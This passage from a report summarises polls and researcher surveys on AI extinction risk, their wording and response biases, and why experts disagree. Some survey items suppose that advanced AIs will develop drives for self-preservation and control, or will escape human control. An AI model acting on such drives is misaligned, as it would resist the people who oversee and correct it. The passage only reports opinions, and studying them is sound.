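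The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, the week after Coxon resigned. The Blaze reports that 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, similar to the total of about two thirds that leads The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The total combines people who are almost certain of disaster with people who might think it is possible but unlikely.

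In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about the danger, with 17% of each almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Opinion was more divided on a pause, which 58% of people on the left and 44% on the right supported.

We can't use the two polls to tell whether fear has grown. YouGov asked how likely destruction was, while Public First asked how large the risk was, and someone can think an event is unlikely but still consider it a significant risk. "Somewhat likely" could also mean 20% to one person and 60% to another.

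Neither set of questions asked people to compare extinction with fraud or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi's participants came closer. In the June experiment, they rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms. They expected both kinds to have a similar impact if they happened, which is surprising because existential harm would mean the end of humanity. Perhaps people use such scales to express a general level of alarm.

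The Yahoo News poll also found that 85% of people who had used chatbots considered them at least somewhat helpful, so many Americans who expect AI to get out of control must be using it and finding it useful. The two can be consistent, just as people can drive cars while worrying about the climate. But if believing that extinction is possible changes so little in people's everyday lives, it may not displace many of their other concerns either.

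### What AI researchers put first

AI Impacts, the project that published the conversation with Hanson, has surveyed researchers four times. It conducted the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026.

| Round | Respondents | Median probability of a very bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% |
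| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% |

The first two medians, from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, are for a long-run effect that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The later two are for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and they cover misuse as well as loss of control. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered one version of the question in 2023, and the middle 90% of individual answers ran from 0% to 70%.

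Even so, most of them worry more about something other than loss of control. In the 2024 round, respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme".

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
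| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian governments use AI to control people | 69–72% |
| Growing inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% |

The median estimate of a very bad outcome had just doubled, yet far more researchers were worried about false information than about a powerful AI with the wrong goals. We would not expect this if fear of extinction had crowded out all other concerns. It may still have crowded out some, since concern about false information might have been even higher without the debate about extinction.

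Most respondents (72%) also favoured giving AI safety research more or much more support. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, likewise found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. "Safety research" can include work on present harms, so these answers don't show that respondents put extinction risk first. Researchers disagreed about which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%.

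### Who answers these surveys?

AI Impacts sent its 2024 invitation to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The rate in 2023 was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues. Portfolio notes that researchers at the top AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less. The answers predate all the incidents of 2026.

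People who worry about extinction may be keener to answer questions about it. About half of the respondents in 2024 put the chance of a very bad outcome at 10% or more. If only 30% of those who didn't respond would have said the same, the figure for everyone invited would be

0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 30% ≈ 32%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023, which is somewhat reassuring. But researchers can compare response rates only by traits they know for everyone invited, and they don't know what the majority who didn't respond think about extinction.

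Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts survey's questions and declined to take part because of their subject. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, and argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it. AI Impacts replies that in 2023 it asked about such outcomes in four different wordings. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single wording, but this doesn't fully answer Dietterich, who objects to the perspective of the survey as a whole.

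Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. When researchers put a version of the same question to the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the kind of people who chose to attend, and also mentions changes in the wording and more than two years of AI progress.

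O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their own worries and got a very different result. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a member of the survey team takes the results to suggest that researchers are not concerned about existential risk. The survey's response rate was even lower, at about 4%.

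The two surveys' results are compatible. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10% and be nearly certain that AI will flood the internet with lies. Asked for a single main concern, she may well name the lies, so she would count as worried about extinction in one survey but not in the other. We therefore can't infer from the 3% that researchers dismiss extinction, or from the median of 10% that they consider it their main concern.

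Answers spread out more when people can pick several risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Random picks would have given each area 12.5%. Of the experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose the centralisation of power, and 22.1% chose disinformation. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%, which put a concern close to loss of control just behind harms that are already happening. The five-year limit made experts less likely to pick risks they expect later.

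In the most recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, after the summer's incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most thought the main risks came from how people would use AI. Yet 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Even if the respondents are typical of researchers in general, a sample this small gives the 30% figure a margin of error of about nine points either way.

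### Why researchers disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines which beliefs lie behind these answers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a large machine learning conference, and 111 answered. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. Only about ten were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field found through an AI safety fellowship programme, so that group's average answers are very uncertain.

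| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% |
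| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

Field defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate them. It is reasonable to hold both views, because someone can think newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want specialists to work on it.

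The other answers tended to go together. People who expected AIs to be mere tools also tended to think the risks were overstated and an off switch would be enough. Those who expected AIs to develop their own drives gave more weight to catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". The disagreement therefore seems to be largely about how machines will behave, and less about whether present harms matter more than future ones.

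Respondents also varied in how well they knew the arguments. In Field's survey, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. It might, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who find the arguments weak may stop reading early. The safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard machine learning methods.
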